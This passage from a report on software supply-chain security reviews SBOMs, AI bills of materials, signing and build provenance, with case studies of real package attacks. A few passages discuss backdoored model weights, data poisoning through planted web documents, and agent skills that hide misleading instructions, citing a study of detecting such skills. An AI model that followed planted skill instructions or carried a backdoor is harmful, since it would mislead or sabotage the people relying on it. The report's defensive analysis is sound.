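The firm's search would also miss a programmer who installed LiteLLM on a laptop that morning to try an idea. The programmer released nothing from the laptop, so there was no SBOM to search. PyPI warns that attackers target developers' machines because tokens stored on them may let attackers publish malicious versions of more packages.

The AI company Perplexity has released Bumblebee, a free tool for this purpose. It collects the names and versions of packages, extensions and developer tools on Mac and Linux machines and compares them with a list of known bad ones. According to the documentation in Phantom's *bumblebee*, a copy of the project, an SBOM shows what a company shipped, whereas Bumblebee shows what is on a developer's disk now. If the programmer had deleted LiteLLM before the scan, Bumblebee might find nothing, although the credentials would still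 be compromised.

An SBOM does not by itself keep a malicious package out of a build. The pipeline in the example had an SBOM and built the malicious version anyway. It would have needed a separate rule to reject the package, and at 11:30 that rule would have had no notice to act on. The trade article *Perplexity Bumblebee Shakes Loose Hidden Threats on Dev Desktops* therefore gives SBOMs too much credit when it suggests that attackers are moving to laptops because SBOMs in build pipelines ensure that the correct version of each package gets through.

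### Recording the model and the dataset

The assistant's SBOM has so far left out the model and the dataset, the two parts that make the assistant an AI product. CISA's minimum elements apply to AI software, but SBOM authors may exclude files that aren't code, and the hash field is for executable files. The firm could therefore omit both parts and still meet the minimum elements.

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published *Software Bill of Materials for AI*, a voluntary list of 50 elements, grouped in seven clusters, to add to an ordinary SBOM. The metadata cluster describes the SBOM itself, much as CISA's fields do. The system cluster covers the product as a whole, including its components, the data flows between them, and whether the supplier uses customers' data to improve the model. The model and dataset clusters are the longest of the remaining five, with 13 and 10 elements.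 The infrastructure cluster lists the software needed to run the system and links to a separate list of hardware. The security cluster covers protective measures, certifications and known vulnerabilities, and the last cluster covers performance measures such as resistance to manipulation and uptime.

The firm's main entries for its model and dataset might look like this.

| Element | Model | Dataset |
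|---|---|---|
| Name | guest-model, version 3 | guest-questions-2025 |
| Hash | c04e… (weights file) | 5d92… (dataset file) |
| Description | Answers hotel guests' questions; unreliable on prices | Private; used for fine-tuning |
| Origin | Fine-tuned from a downloaded open-weight model | Emails from 12 hotels, with answers written by staff |
| Properties or content | Transformer with 8 billion parameters; text only | 20,000 questions and answers in JSON format |
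| Training or processing | Supervised fine-tuning on guest-questions-2025 | Duplicates removed; topics labelled by a program |
| Sensitivity | Not an element for models | Contains guests' names and booking details |
| Licence | Open weights; training data not published | Owned by the firm |

The origin entry is probably the most valuable. If researchers found a backdoor in the downloaded model, the firm could search for every product derived from it, as it did for LiteLLM. Nobody could do this for the models trained on LAION-5B.

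The firm can describe its own 20,000 examples in detail, but it knows very little about the far larger collection of text used to train the model it downloaded. It can accurately list that dataset only as "unknown". The model's maker knows what the dataset contains but may prefer not to disclose it. If an attacker planted 250 documents on the web, they would most likely have ended up in that undocumented dataset.

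The entry about the model's origin is also only a declaration. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the new model's hash differs from its parent's, and a buyer can't confirm the relationship by comparing the two. A hotel can still use the new model's hash to check that its copy is the one the firm described.

A model that runs on another company's servers is even harder to record, because the firm using it would have no weights file to hash. CISA leaves any extra fields for such services to future work.

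The working group also considered an element recording how much an AI system can decide by itself but left it out, partly because different countries may handle this through safety rules. The gap is regrettable for anyone assessing sabotage, because a compromised assistant that can only answer questions could mislead guests, while one that can cancel bookings could leave a hotel empty. The list may well grow. *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), published by the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, says the group is expected to adapt it as the technology develops.

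### Listed components can still be malicious

An SBOM lists the components that somebody declared or a tool detected, but it doesn't show that any of them is harmless. An SBOM for a Linux system with the backdoored XZ release would have given the release's correct name, version, producer and hash, and no vulnerability notice would have matched it until Freund found the backdoor. An SBOM for Orion would have been even less help, because the intruders put their code inside SolarWinds' own program and added no outside component for a tool to list. A poisoned model would also have a complete and truthful entry if its makers didn't know about the poison.

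The G7 working group accepts that an SBOM for AI is not enough by itself and wants companies to connect it to vulnerability scanners and security notices. These make the SBOM much more useful, but both mostly cover known problems.

Comparing the SBOMs of two successive releases could sometimes reveal an attack earlier. The malicious Mastra versions added a dependency whose name resembled that of a popular date library, and a reviewer who noticed it might have questioned it. To prevent harm, the reviewer would have to compare the list of planned packages with the previous SBOM before the pipeline installed any of them. In a product with thousands of components that change every week, most new dependencies would be harmless, and a busy reviewer could easily approve this one.

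The tools that build a product can also be missing from its SBOM. CISA defines a dependency as a component that another one needs to operate. Trivy only scanned LiteLLM for vulnerabilities in the pipeline, and LiteLLM doesn't need it to operate. A complete SBOM for LiteLLM could therefore have left out Trivy, the component through which the attacker probably got in. Build provenance, a signed record of how a file was made, covers more of these tools.

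## Measurements of SBOM quality, surveys of use and legal duties

An SBOM can leave out a component that a buyer needs to find, such as the copy of FFmpeg inside OpenCV. Most SBOMs come from programs called generators. Researchers test generators by running several on the same software and comparing the results with a component list obtained another way. Recall is the share of the software's components that a generator lists, and precision is the share of the listed components that are actually in the software.

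### Generators compared with a known answer

Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compliance*, compared four SBOM generators on 600 popular GitHub projects, 200 in each of three languages. They used each language's own tools to work out the full set of dependencies for Python and Java projects, and took it from the project's lock file for JavaScript. The table shows average precision and recall, in per cent.

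| Generator | Python (precision / recall) | Java (precision / recall) | JavaScript (precision / recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 33.7 / 57.3 | 46.8 / 38.2 | 88.2 / 86.7 |
| Microsoft SBOM Tool | 44.4 / 66.4 | 79.3 / 98.4 | 87.9 / 80.3 |
| Trivy | 20.3 / 32.3 | 55.7 / 54.9 | 65.1 / 26.5 |
| Syft | 13.2 / 34.1 | 55.7 / 36.9 | 63.8 / 40.0 |

None of the four did well in all three languages. The Python results matter most for AI, because vLLM, LiteLLM and many other AI components are Python packages. Even the best generator, Microsoft's, missed a third of the Python components, and more than half of the components it listed were not in the known answer. It gave the right version for 69.8% of the components it correctly found, or only about 46% of all the Python components (0.664 × 0.698). For GitHub the figure is about 12%. Both figures are rough, because they are products of averages taken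 across projects.

SBOMs sometimes lack library versions because programmers didn't specify them. Across the Python projects in their full sample, Bhuiyan and colleagues found 9,575 cases in which GitHub's SBOM gave no version for a library. In 62% of these, programmers had listed the library in the usual requirements file without a version. Searching for vulnerabilities without a version returns too many results. For the library setuptools, it returned six vulnerabilities, compared with two for an exact version.

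The scores also depend on how researchers establish the ground truth. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) reports strong precision and recall on Python for two SBOM generators, cdxgen and gh-sbom, which exports GitHub's SBOMs. Yet the consistency between their package lists was only 32.83%.

### Why components go missing

Prado, Boinot and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for the causes. They created fresh lock files for 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects and measured what share of the packages in those files each SBOM generator listed. cdxgen listed about 99% in both languages. Syft listed every Rust package but 43.78% of the JavaScript ones, and Trivy listed 83.85% of the Rust packages and 32.71% of the JavaScript ones.

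Most of the JavaScript gap came from development dependencies, the packages that programmers use to build and test software but don't ship. In one project that used npm, Syft listed all 2,249 production dependencies and none of the 4,930 development ones. In projects that used two other package managers, it listed both kinds. Trivy leaves out development dependencies by default, but because of an error it still lists some of the packages they depend on.

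Leaving development dependencies out of an SBOM is reasonable for a hotel that only runs the finished program, but a poor choice for finding supply-chain attacks, which often do their damage during installation. Prado and colleagues therefore want separate SBOMs for development and deployment.

The SBOM generator cdxgen also skipped any lock file in a folder named "examples". It inferred components from file names, and in one case listed a nonexistent package, "for@license". Without a lock file, Syft and Trivy produced an empty SBOM. An automated search of an empty SBOM finds no vulnerable components, even if the product contains some.

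Syft, Trivy and cdxgen also left the supplier field blank for every component. Only cdxgen recorded hashes, so an SBOM from either of the other two can't reveal a swapped file.

A lock file covers only what a package manager installed. In *Poking Around in the Dark*, Reichmann, Krane and colleagues (2026) tested five SBOM generators on programs in six languages, including code added without a package manager. The generators were good at finding managed packages but missed almost all components that the build environment added or that the program loaded while running. The XcodeGhost attackers exploited the build environment, using a corrupted copy of Apple's programming tool to insert malicious code into the apps that developers built with it.

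Some of these omissions are errors only under certain definitions of a component. Reichmann and colleagues point out that code loaded at run time counts as a component for Germany's cybersecurity agency but not under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. Two honest suppliers could therefore produce different SBOMs for the same product and each claim that theirs is complete.

*A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou, 2025) reports better results than Prado and colleagues found in *Mind the Gap*. In tests on 2,414 projects in four languages, Syft and Trivy were accurate and consistent when they worked from lock files. The two papers may conflict less than they seem to, because the worst results in *Mind the Gap* were for JavaScript and came mainly from a decision about scope. Lock files help, but a buyer still needs to know which dependencies the generator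 left out.

### SBOMs for models on Hugging Face

Records for AI models have larger gaps. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (July 2026), Erfan, Ryan and Rahman made an SBOM for each of 97,940 Hugging Face models, all those with more than 100 downloads out of about 2.9 million. They used a free generator from OWASP, an organisation that promotes software security. The generator extracts information from the model's public page and scores the result out of 100. In each of five categories, it awards points in proportion to the share of fields filled.

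| Category | Points available | Average share filled | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 20.0 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40% | 8.0 |
| Basic facts about the model | 20 | 81.75% | 16.4 |
| Model documentation | 30 | 19.51% | 5.9 |
| Links to outside sources | 10 | 68.02% | 6.8 |

These points add up to about 57. The generator then deducts a percentage when important fields are missing, and the average final score was 54.31. The best model got 68.7. These scores overstate how much publishers document, because the required fields include some that the generator fills in itself, such as the name of the data format and a serial number, so an SBOM gets those 20 points even if the publisher has documented nothing.

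Only 39.35% of the SBOMs named a dataset. If researchers found that someone had poisoned a dataset, the other 61% of SBOMs would not show whether their models had used it. Technical limitations appeared in 16.74% of the SBOMs and safety risks in 9.76%. Nearly every SBOM included a description of the model, but only 211 descriptions contained more than placeholder text.

Several fields, including intended use and information about training, were empty in all 97,940 SBOMs. A result that uniform probably comes from the generator rather than the publishers. *ES-Trace* (Xu, Wang and Tan, 2026) reports that the same generator found the technical paper for a model called OLMo 2 but recorded its energy consumption as missing, although the paper gives a figure. *ES-Trace* also scored 26 models that can write code on how much their makers disclosed about ethical sourcing. The average score rose from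 1.77 to 2.82 out of 5 when the scoring covered the documents each model's page referred to as well as the page itself. A generator that doesn't read linked papers would miss facts about training data in the same way.

### Complete records can still be false

A completeness score measures how many fields are filled in. A publisher who made up a dataset name would score as well as one who gave the real name, and better than one who left the field blank. Rewarding high scores could therefore make the records less accurate.

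Honest publishers also make false entries. Xu and colleagues found models that linked to documents describing a different model or version. Companies share documents across a family of models and revise documents without changing the model. A buyer might read about safety tests on one version and install another.

Ordinary SBOMs can list a package under the wrong name. One JavaScript project that Prado and colleagues examined used the name of a popular package, react-dom, as an alias for a modified version from another publisher. Syft recorded the modified package's real name, but cdxgen and Trivy recorded the alias. A search of the cdxgen or Trivy SBOM for the modified package would find nothing, and a search for react-dom would produce a false match.

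An attacker might also falsify an SBOM. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), a literature review, describes research on parser confusion, which exploits differences in how programs read the same file and could let an attacker manipulate what an SBOM generator records. A company can reduce this risk by generating its SBOM during the build.

### Producing SBOMs and using them

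Organisations can produce SBOMs for years without anyone reading them. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, 2026) summarises a July 2025 meeting of 12 people from six US government agencies. The rules kept speakers anonymous, which probably made them more candid, but outsiders can't check their claims.

Participants thought generators were close to producing good SBOMs, though only with effort from the user. Getting SBOMs from suppliers was harder. Some suppliers said they couldn't provide one, sent a partial list, or admitted to using open-source software but didn't name it. One participant's agency asks for the source code and makes its own SBOM, and another agency relies on its size as a customer, neither of which a small buyer could do.

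Agencies that had SBOMs still needed other data to act on them, and one participant called the quality of the data and tools frustrating. Few suppliers issued VEX statements. Participants said that sharing vulnerability information could expose a company to legal action, and mentioned the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case against SolarWinds.

Surveys also show that few organisations produce SBOMs and fewer use them. *Establishing a Baseline of Software Supply Chain Security Task Adoption* (2025) ranks producing SBOMs among the 11 least adopted security tasks it measured, and concludes from interviews that organisations are not yet using them. It cites an earlier study by Xia and colleagues, with 17 interviews and 65 survey responses from 15 countries, that also found little use. Bhuiyan and colleagues cite a Linux Foundation survey of 412 organisations in which many were unfamiliar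 with SBOMs. *Augmenting Software Bills of Materials with Software Vulnerability Description* (2025) mentions interviews with ten practitioners in Italy that found low adoption despite strong interest in supply-chain problems. Most of these samples are small. People who agree to discuss SBOMs also probably know more about them than others do, so general use may be even lower.

Nobody seems to have measured whether SBOMs shorten the response to a real incident. The surveys cover what organisations do, and the evidence from the summit is opinion. One participant said that using an SBOM to find the changed components, instead of analysing a whole new version, "seemed to be a big help", which is encouraging but is one person's impression of routine work. A fair test would give similar teams the same vulnerability notice, let only half of them use SBOMs, and record how long each took to list the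 affected products and how many it missed.

*Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a supply and demand problem for AI. Suppliers don't know which facts to record, so toolmakers don't know what to build, and buyers can't ask for anything specific. The memo proposes that industry and government agree on a short list of basic facts about models and datasets.

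Buyers could meanwhile require suppliers to know what their AI products contain and to answer questions about it, without demanding a particular document. The payment card industry already has a similar rule for software. Friedman and Leiserson admit that buyers would then have to trust the supplier's word, so they want the requirement to lead to full SBOMs by a set date. They also expect the makers of the most widely used models to keep treating training data as a trade secret. Suppliers following their list would have to mark that data as missing.

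### What the law requires

The EU imposes the broadest duty. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, SBOMs become mandatory for software products sold in the EU from December 2027, according to Prado and colleagues. The Act, adopted in 2024, requires SBOMs to cover at least top-level dependencies. Like the US guidance of 2021, this minimum would let the firm with the hotel assistant omit Starlette, the component with the BadHost flaw.

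The Act's reporting duty starts earlier, on 11 September 2026. Manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products and severe security incidents, and send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of either. The Act does not require them to keep an SBOM for another 15 months, but a manufacturer with many products may want one sooner because it will need to know which products contain a vulnerable component.

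US federal policy has moved away from uniform requirements. A 2021 executive order made SBOMs part of federal purchasing policy, and later memoranda told agencies to obtain statements from suppliers that they had developed their software securely, and to obtain SBOMs where appropriate. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a law firm's summary from June, reports that the White House budget office withdrew those memoranda in January 2026. The replacement, M-26-05, lets each agency decide what to require according to risk. The 2021 order remains in force, but people disagree about what it requires on SBOMs. Hamer and colleagues describe it as requiring a complete SBOM from every company that sells software to the government, while participants at their summit agreed that its language on SBOMs was voluntary.

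Some US sectors have firmer rules. Since March 2023, companies seeking approval for medical devices that the law classes as "cyber devices" have had to submit an SBOM, and the regulator can refuse an application if the SBOM is inadequate. For internet-connected vehicles, the Commerce Department first proposed that companies file an SBOM or a hardware equivalent every year. After companies objected that the information was sensitive, the department instead required them to keep records and hand them over on request.

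The G7 list for AI is voluntary. Friedman and Leiserson argue that "minimum elements" can't serve as a minimum if nobody has to include them. Morgan Lewis expects the list to influence contracts anyway, and notes that it overlaps with the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act will require for high-risk systems.

### Are SBOMs worth the effort?

Sceptics can point to the false alarms that SBOMs produce. Zhou and colleagues made accurate SBOMs from lock files and checked the resulting vulnerability reports by hand. In their case study, 92.0% of the alarms were false, mostly because the product never ran the vulnerable code. Tracing which functions a program calls removed 61.9% of the false alarms. Out of every 100 alarms, that would leave 8 real ones and about 35 false ones, assuming that the filter removed nothing real. Engineers would spend far less time on false alarms, but most of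 the alarms they checked would still be false.

Evidence from the summit and surveys also supports the sceptics. Hamer and colleagues report that companies at earlier meetings treated SBOMs as a formality and did the minimum. A buyer who checks only that a file has arrived gives the supplier no reason to make it accurate. Better SBOM generators won't fix this unless buyers also start using the contents and complaining about errors.

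The argument for SBOMs is that a company can't protect or repair components it doesn't know it has. The best evidence is the Log4j flaw, discovered in 2021. Developers released a fix fairly quickly, but organisations lacked good inventories and struggled to find the products that needed it. Reichmann and colleagues cite a US government review board's warning that the flaw could persist for "a decade or longer". This shows that finding components is a problem, but not that SBOMs of today's quality would have solved it. Zhou and colleagues' filter for removing false alarms also needed an accurate list of components to start from.

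The two cases conflict less than they seem, because SBOMs are more useful to some people than to others. A small team that keeps lock files can search those instead, since they already hold most of what an SBOM would contain. A buyer has no access to the supplier's lock files and may have to take the product apart to learn what is inside. Buyers therefore have the most to gain from SBOMs, but they depend on suppliers who may have little reason to provide good ones. The EU's duty could change that if regulators check the contents, but a supplier could comply by listing only the top-level dependencies, which would leave out most of what a buyer needs to search.

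## Signing and build provenance: how they work and which attacks they stop

An SBOM can't reveal tampering inside a supplier's own program, such as the SolarWinds backdoor. Detecting it requires evidence about where a file came from and how it was built. Digital signatures and build provenance provide some of this evidence, and both rely on hashes.

### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any size into a number of fixed length. SHA-256, the most common one, produces a number usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash, so matching hashes are very strong evidence that two files are identical. They don't show who made the file, though, and an attacker who can replace a file on a website can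 often also replace the hash published beside it.

A file's maker has two linked keys, a private one that stays secret and a public one that anyone can have. A program signs the file by combining the file's hash with the private key. Anyone with the public key can then check that somebody who held the private key signed this exact file. Users still have to find out whose public key it is, and the signer has to keep the private key safe for years, because a thief who copies it can sign malware that passes the same check.

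Sigstore, a free signing service, avoids long-lived keys. When a project builds a release on GitHub, GitHub can issue the build an identity token that names the project's repository and workflow. The build creates a new pair of keys and sends the public key and the token to Sigstore. Sigstore checks the token and returns a certificate, valid for only a few minutes, that links the key to that identity. The build signs the file and discards the private key, so nobody can steal it later. Sigstore also records the signature in a public log, which lets people confirm years afterwards that the build signed the file while the certificate was valid. Maintainers can search the log for signatures they didn't expect.

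### What build provenance records

Build provenance adds a record of which source code went into a file, which builder processed it and how. Many tools write it in the format of in-toto, an open framework for signed statements about software. An in-toto attestation has a subject, which lists files and their hashes, and a predicate, which contains a claim about those files. The claim can be about the build or, for example, a code review or a vulnerability scan. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) notes that in-toto layouts can also name who may perform each step. A verifier can then reject a file if the wrong party performed a step.

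A provenance record is more useful the harder it is to falsify. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an open-source project, publishes a specification that grades this difficulty, with four levels in its Build track.

| Build level | Main requirement | Tampering it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | A record of how the package was built, possibly unsigned or incomplete | None, though it helps to catch mistakes |
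| 2 | A hosted build platform creates and signs the record | Changes after the build |
| 3 | The platform also stops builds from influencing one another or reaching the signing secret | Changes during the build |

Anyone can forge a level 1 record. Forging a level 2 record takes a deliberate attack, though according to the SLSA specification that attack may be easy. Version 1.2 of the specification also has a source track, which grades the controls on changes to source code.

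### Publishing without a stored password

Many attackers have used stolen npm tokens to publish malware. npm cancelled its long-lived "classic" tokens in December 2025, according to The Hacker News' *npm’s Update to Harden Their Supply Chain, and Points to Consider* (2026), but maintainers can still create tokens that last 90 days and bypass two-factor authentication.

Trusted publishing removes the need for a stored token. A maintainer tells the registry which repository and workflow may publish a package. When that workflow runs, the registry checks the workflow's identity token and issues a credential that expires within minutes.

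The registry has to identify the repository correctly, and npm did not always do so. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) describes a flaw that Bloom Security found. npm recorded repositories by name, and some names became available again after owners renamed or deleted their repositories. A stranger who claimed an abandoned name could publish new versions of someone else's package, with valid provenance that named the stranger's repository. GitHub, which owns npm, says it has shipped fixes. npm now ties each new registration to the repository's permanent identity after the first successful release, but GitHub has not said whether older registrations got the same protection. Nobody knows whether attackers used the flaw.

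### One package from download to acceptance

Suppose the firm with the hotel assistant wants to install undici, a JavaScript component for making web requests. The workflow release.yml in the repository nodejs/undici publishes undici's releases. A full check would go as follows.

1. The installer downloads the package and computes its hash.
2. It downloads the attestation and compares the hash recorded there with the one it has computed.
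3. It checks the signature, confirms that Sigstore issued the certificate, and uses the public log to confirm that the signing took place while the certificate was valid.
4. It compares the repository and workflow named in the certificate with those the firm expects for undici.

The installer accepts the package only if everything agrees, and otherwise refuses it before any of its code runs. The firm has to supply the expected repository itself, because an installer that accepted any valid attestation would also accept one from a repository an attacker had just set up.

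The firm can also be too strict. Santos-Grueiro examined 165 packages that had at least two releases signed using short-lived certificates. A rule requiring the whole identity to stay the same between releases raised an alert for 75.8% of the packages, largely because the certificates name a branch or tag and many projects use a new tag for each release. Ignoring the branch or tag cut this to 13.9%.

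An installer can also compare each release with earlier ones. pnpm, an alternative installer for npm packages, has an optional setting that refuses a release with weaker evidence than a previous release. It would refuse version 6.19.3 of undici-types, a companion package, because that version has no provenance and earlier ones do. npm lists the same publishing account before and after the change, so a maintainer may have published that version by hand.

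### Rebuilding the published file

An independent party can test a provenance record by rebuilding the same source code. If the build is reproducible, the result will be identical to the published file. But an outsider first has to find out which version of the source, which tools and which commands produced the file (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026, *Reproducibility is Not Enough*).

They tried this with 34,005 packages from four registries, using only information available through the registry. When they built each package twice, at least 93% of the pairs in every registry were identical, but matching the published file was much harder. They rebuilt 50.9% of the npm packages without provenance, and 52.9% of those rebuilds matched after they set aside harmless differences such as timestamps, so about 27% of the packages they tried in this group matched (0.509 × 0.529). For PyPI, the equivalent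 figure is about 32%. Both figures would be lower for the registries as a whole, because the sample left out packages with no link to a public repository.

Most of the mismatches investigated had innocent causes. One Python package differed because the project had never specified which version of a build tool to use, and its makers had used 3.2.3 while the rebuild used 3.2.6. Provenance made the right source easier to find, but it raised the share of packages that matched by at most 3.6 percentage points in any given set. On npm and PyPI, then, a mismatch is only a reason to investigate. Rebuilding works better for Linux distributions such as Debian, which build packages on their own machines and keep the necessary records.

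### SolarWinds

Orion's signature was valid because SolarWinds signed the file after the intruders had altered it. Provenance might not have helped either, because the intruders' tool worked on the build machine, and a record made there could have correctly listed the clean source code. SLSA Level 3 would have helped only if SolarWinds had built Orion on a hardened platform that the intruders couldn't take over. A SLSA working draft adds a separate track for detecting tampering with the build environment, which addresses this problem more directly.

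Comparing independent builds before release, as SolarWinds now does, would have been the best control, provided the intruders hadn't reached every build environment. Customers could not have done this themselves because Orion's source code is private.

### XZ Utils

Anyone could have found the extra piece that the XZ backdoor needed by comparing the released archive with the public source. But legitimate archives often contain extra files too, so a reviewer would have had to notice that this particular difference was suspicious. Solarin and colleagues identified 185 causes of mismatch in four other registries, and 28 of them were files that an automated workflow had generated and nobody had stored with the source.

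Linux distributions could instead have accepted only archives that a hosted platform had built from the public repository. Jia Tan would then have had to put the missing part of the backdoor in the repository, where other people might have read it. That would have made discovery more likely but far from certain, because the rest of the backdoor was already there and nobody had noticed it.

### A hijacked maintainer account

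On 31 March 2026 an attacker used the lead maintainer's npm account to publish two malicious versions of Axios. Unlike earlier releases, they had not come through a trusted publisher, so pnpm's optional check would have refused both.

Santos-Grueiro replayed that check on 12 attacks from 2018 to 2026 that used a maintainer's stolen token or account. It flagged 17 of the 41 malicious releases, all from packages that had previously published provenance or similar evidence. The check looks for the loss of such evidence, so it can't flag attacks on packages that never had any, such as LiteLLM before its attack. In a larger set of 1,654 attacked npm packages, only 17.5% had earlier evidence.

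The attackers in these cases hadn't tried to get past the check, but Santos-Grueiro estimates that they could have for 15 of the 17 flagged releases, mostly by attaching provenance from their own repositories. A policy that names the expected repository would close this gap for packages with a registered pipeline.

Maintainers can also set npm to refuse uploads made with a token. That setting would have blocked the 20 releases that attackers published with only a stolen token, but none of the other 21, because those attackers controlled the account itself. A strict one-day cooldown, which needs no signature, would have kept out 36 of the 41, since most malicious releases disappeared within hours.

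### A compromised pipeline with truthful records

InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that attackers took six minutes to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a family of web development tools, through the project's own pipeline. Three months earlier, in February 2026, The Hacker News had argued that universal trusted publishing would almost completely end such attacks.

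SLSA (2026) traces the attack to a misconfigured workflow that ran a stranger's proposed change with the project's permissions, much as happened at Trivy. The attackers contaminated stored files that the release workflow later reused, and stole the workflow's identity token. The resulting provenance was valid and correctly named the repository, workflow and builder, so the check described for undici would have accepted the packages. The worm then spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral.

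Several reports described this provenance as level 3, but the SLSA project says that npm's built-in provenance reaches only level 2 and that a level 3 platform would have prevented the contamination. The project has an interest in defending its specification, but the argument is sound, because level 3 forbids builds from contaminating one another's stored files. Level 3 also requires the platform to prevent the build from accessing signing secrets. On GitHub, a project currently reaches level 3 by calling a shared workflow, so it must trust whoever controls that workflow.

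Monitoring could have limited the damage. A test in the release workflow caught a problem, and both malicious runs ended in failure, but the packages had already been published. An alert for packages published by failed runs would have flagged them within minutes.

The same kind of attack hit Red Hat on 1 June. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hijack Red Hat npm Scope to Steal Cloud Secrets* reports that the attackers used the pipeline's own short-lived tokens to publish malicious versions of 32 packages in 72 seconds.

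Level 3 doesn't help if the attacker can change the source code. In September, an attacker who could already edit the dforge-mcp project rewrote its release workflow and published a backdoored version with valid provenance. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* says the backdoored version remained the latest for under 36 minutes. In August, someone took over the GitHub account behind keyv, a popular caching library, and released poisoned versions with valid provenance, according to SC Media's *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm*.

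The useful control here is to require a second person to approve every change to the source and the release workflow. SLSA's source track can record whether that review happened, and customers can refuse releases without it. The rule works only if the attacker controls a single account and the reviewer reads the change properly. Provenance was still of some use in the dforge-mcp case, because Sigstore's log still identified the attacker's change after the package was gone.

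### How many projects sign and how many users check

npm introduced provenance based on Sigstore in 2023 and PyPI followed in 2024, according to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026). Santos-Grueiro found it in 51.4% of popular npm packages and 25.9% of randomly chosen ones. In an overlapping set of samples, 40% of PyPI packages had provenance on at least one release. All these samples contain only packages that release new versions regularly. Solarin and colleagues looked at the latest release of packages across npm, PyPI and two other registries, and found attestations for only 2.0% to 6.6%, depending on the registry. The higher figures are a better guide to the components that a company is likely to depend on, and the lower ones to everything an installer could fetch.

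Little is known about how often users check the records. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub repositories that turn on pnpm's comparison with earlier releases, which is off by default. The count excludes private repositories, but it is tiny compared with the millions of packages on npm. Of the 4,516 repositories, 37.1% exempt at least one release, and 290 exempt whole packages. Exempting all of Axios to allow one legitimate old-style release would also allow a release from the attacker.

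People make exemptions because the check blocks legitimate software. With the check on, one version of pnpm failed to install 1.6% of the 1,000 most popular npm packages and 7.6% of a sample of recently updated ones. A single security fix to the semver package, which a maintainer published by hand in 2023, caused 14 of the 16 failures among the popular packages. A company that refuses such a fix could be less safe than one that installs it without provenance.

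Checking every attestation for every transitive dependency also takes a lot of work. SLSA suggests that a trusted organisation could do the work once and publish a signed summary, which installers would check instead. This would suit coding agents, because a check built into the installer runs whether a person or an agent asked for the package. Bloom estimates that coding agents install close to 350 packages a month on a typical developer's machine, usually without anyone reviewing them.

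### Signed models and training records

A company can sign a model the same way it signs a program. Large models usually come as several files, so the publisher can hash each one and sign the complete list. The list should include any scripts. In the fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter on Hugging Face, the malware was in a script that users ran. If OpenAI had signed only the weights, an attacker could have copied the weights and their genuine signature, then added a malicious script.

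Provenance for a training run would record the hashes of the datasets, training code, settings, starting weights and final weights. *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) proposes a format for this, the Trusted AI Bill of Materials, which describes data, code and AI systems as separate objects, each with a signed hash, and links them. For the hotel assistant, the signed links would run from the 20,000 guest questions and the training code to the trained weights, and from those to the software that answers guests. The SBOM for AI in the earlier example could only declare the model's origin. With TAIBOM, a hotel could check that each listed file was the one the firm had signed for, and a flawed library could be traced to the models trained with it.

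The signatures don't prove that the firm trained the model on those files, because it could sign a false list. The record would be harder to falsify if an isolated training platform generated it automatically, as level 3 requires for software builds. An outsider can't check the record by repeating the training, because two runs on the same files give different weights. For a large model, repeating the training would also cost about as much as the original run. A buyer of a model therefore has to trust whoever kept the record more than a buyer of reproducible software does.

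Safronov and colleagues list other limits. "Trusted" in their system doesn't mean secure, and they have no procedure yet for withdrawing signatures after someone discovers a poisoned dataset. Datasets can also be too large to sign in full, so they suggest signing a sample of the blocks. A random check of 1% of all blocks has about a 92% chance of including at least one altered block if an attacker changed 250 of them (1 − 0.99²⁵⁰), but only a 1% chance if all the changes fit into one block. The sample also has to be unpredictable, or the attacker can avoid it.

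Hash checks can detect data poisoning only if the attacker adds the poison after the data has been hashed. If the attacker's documents arrived through a web crawl, the developer would hash and sign them with everything else.

### Backdoored weights and misleading text

A signing program processes the bytes of a model file without running the model, so its signature is equally valid whether the weights are sound or backdoored. A company that doesn't know its model has a backdoor will sign it in good faith. Provenance also helps reviewers less with models than with ordinary software, because it leads them to a vast amount of training data instead of readable source code.

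Signatures have a similar limit for skills, the instruction files that agents load. A signature can show who published a skill and that nobody has changed it since, but it doesn't stop an agent from following misleading instructions in the skill. Badhe and Tiwari (2026) tested this in *Agent Skill Security* with a store of 327 harmless skills and malicious ones that they created. Some of the malicious skills had missing signatures, altered contents or outdated versions. Others had valid signatures but contained hidden instructions, false descriptions or requests for unnecessary permissions.

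Checking signatures, hashes, versions and permissions, and searching for dangerous commands, still let through 52.9% of the malicious skills. Adding a language model that compared each skill's description with its instructions and permissions cut this to 7.9%, but the combination also rejected 20% of the harmless skills, or about 65 of the 327. The language model alone rejected as many harmless skills and let through 42.9% of the malicious ones, so the other checks caught attacks that it missed.

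## Secure development practice: experiments and field evidence

Secure development practice covers who can change the code, which checks run before a release, and what a company does when it learns of a flaw. It includes reviewing changes carefully and looking for poisoned training data, which a valid signature doesn't prove anyone did. Much of the advice rests on expert judgement, and researchers have measured only parts of it.

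### What NIST asks for

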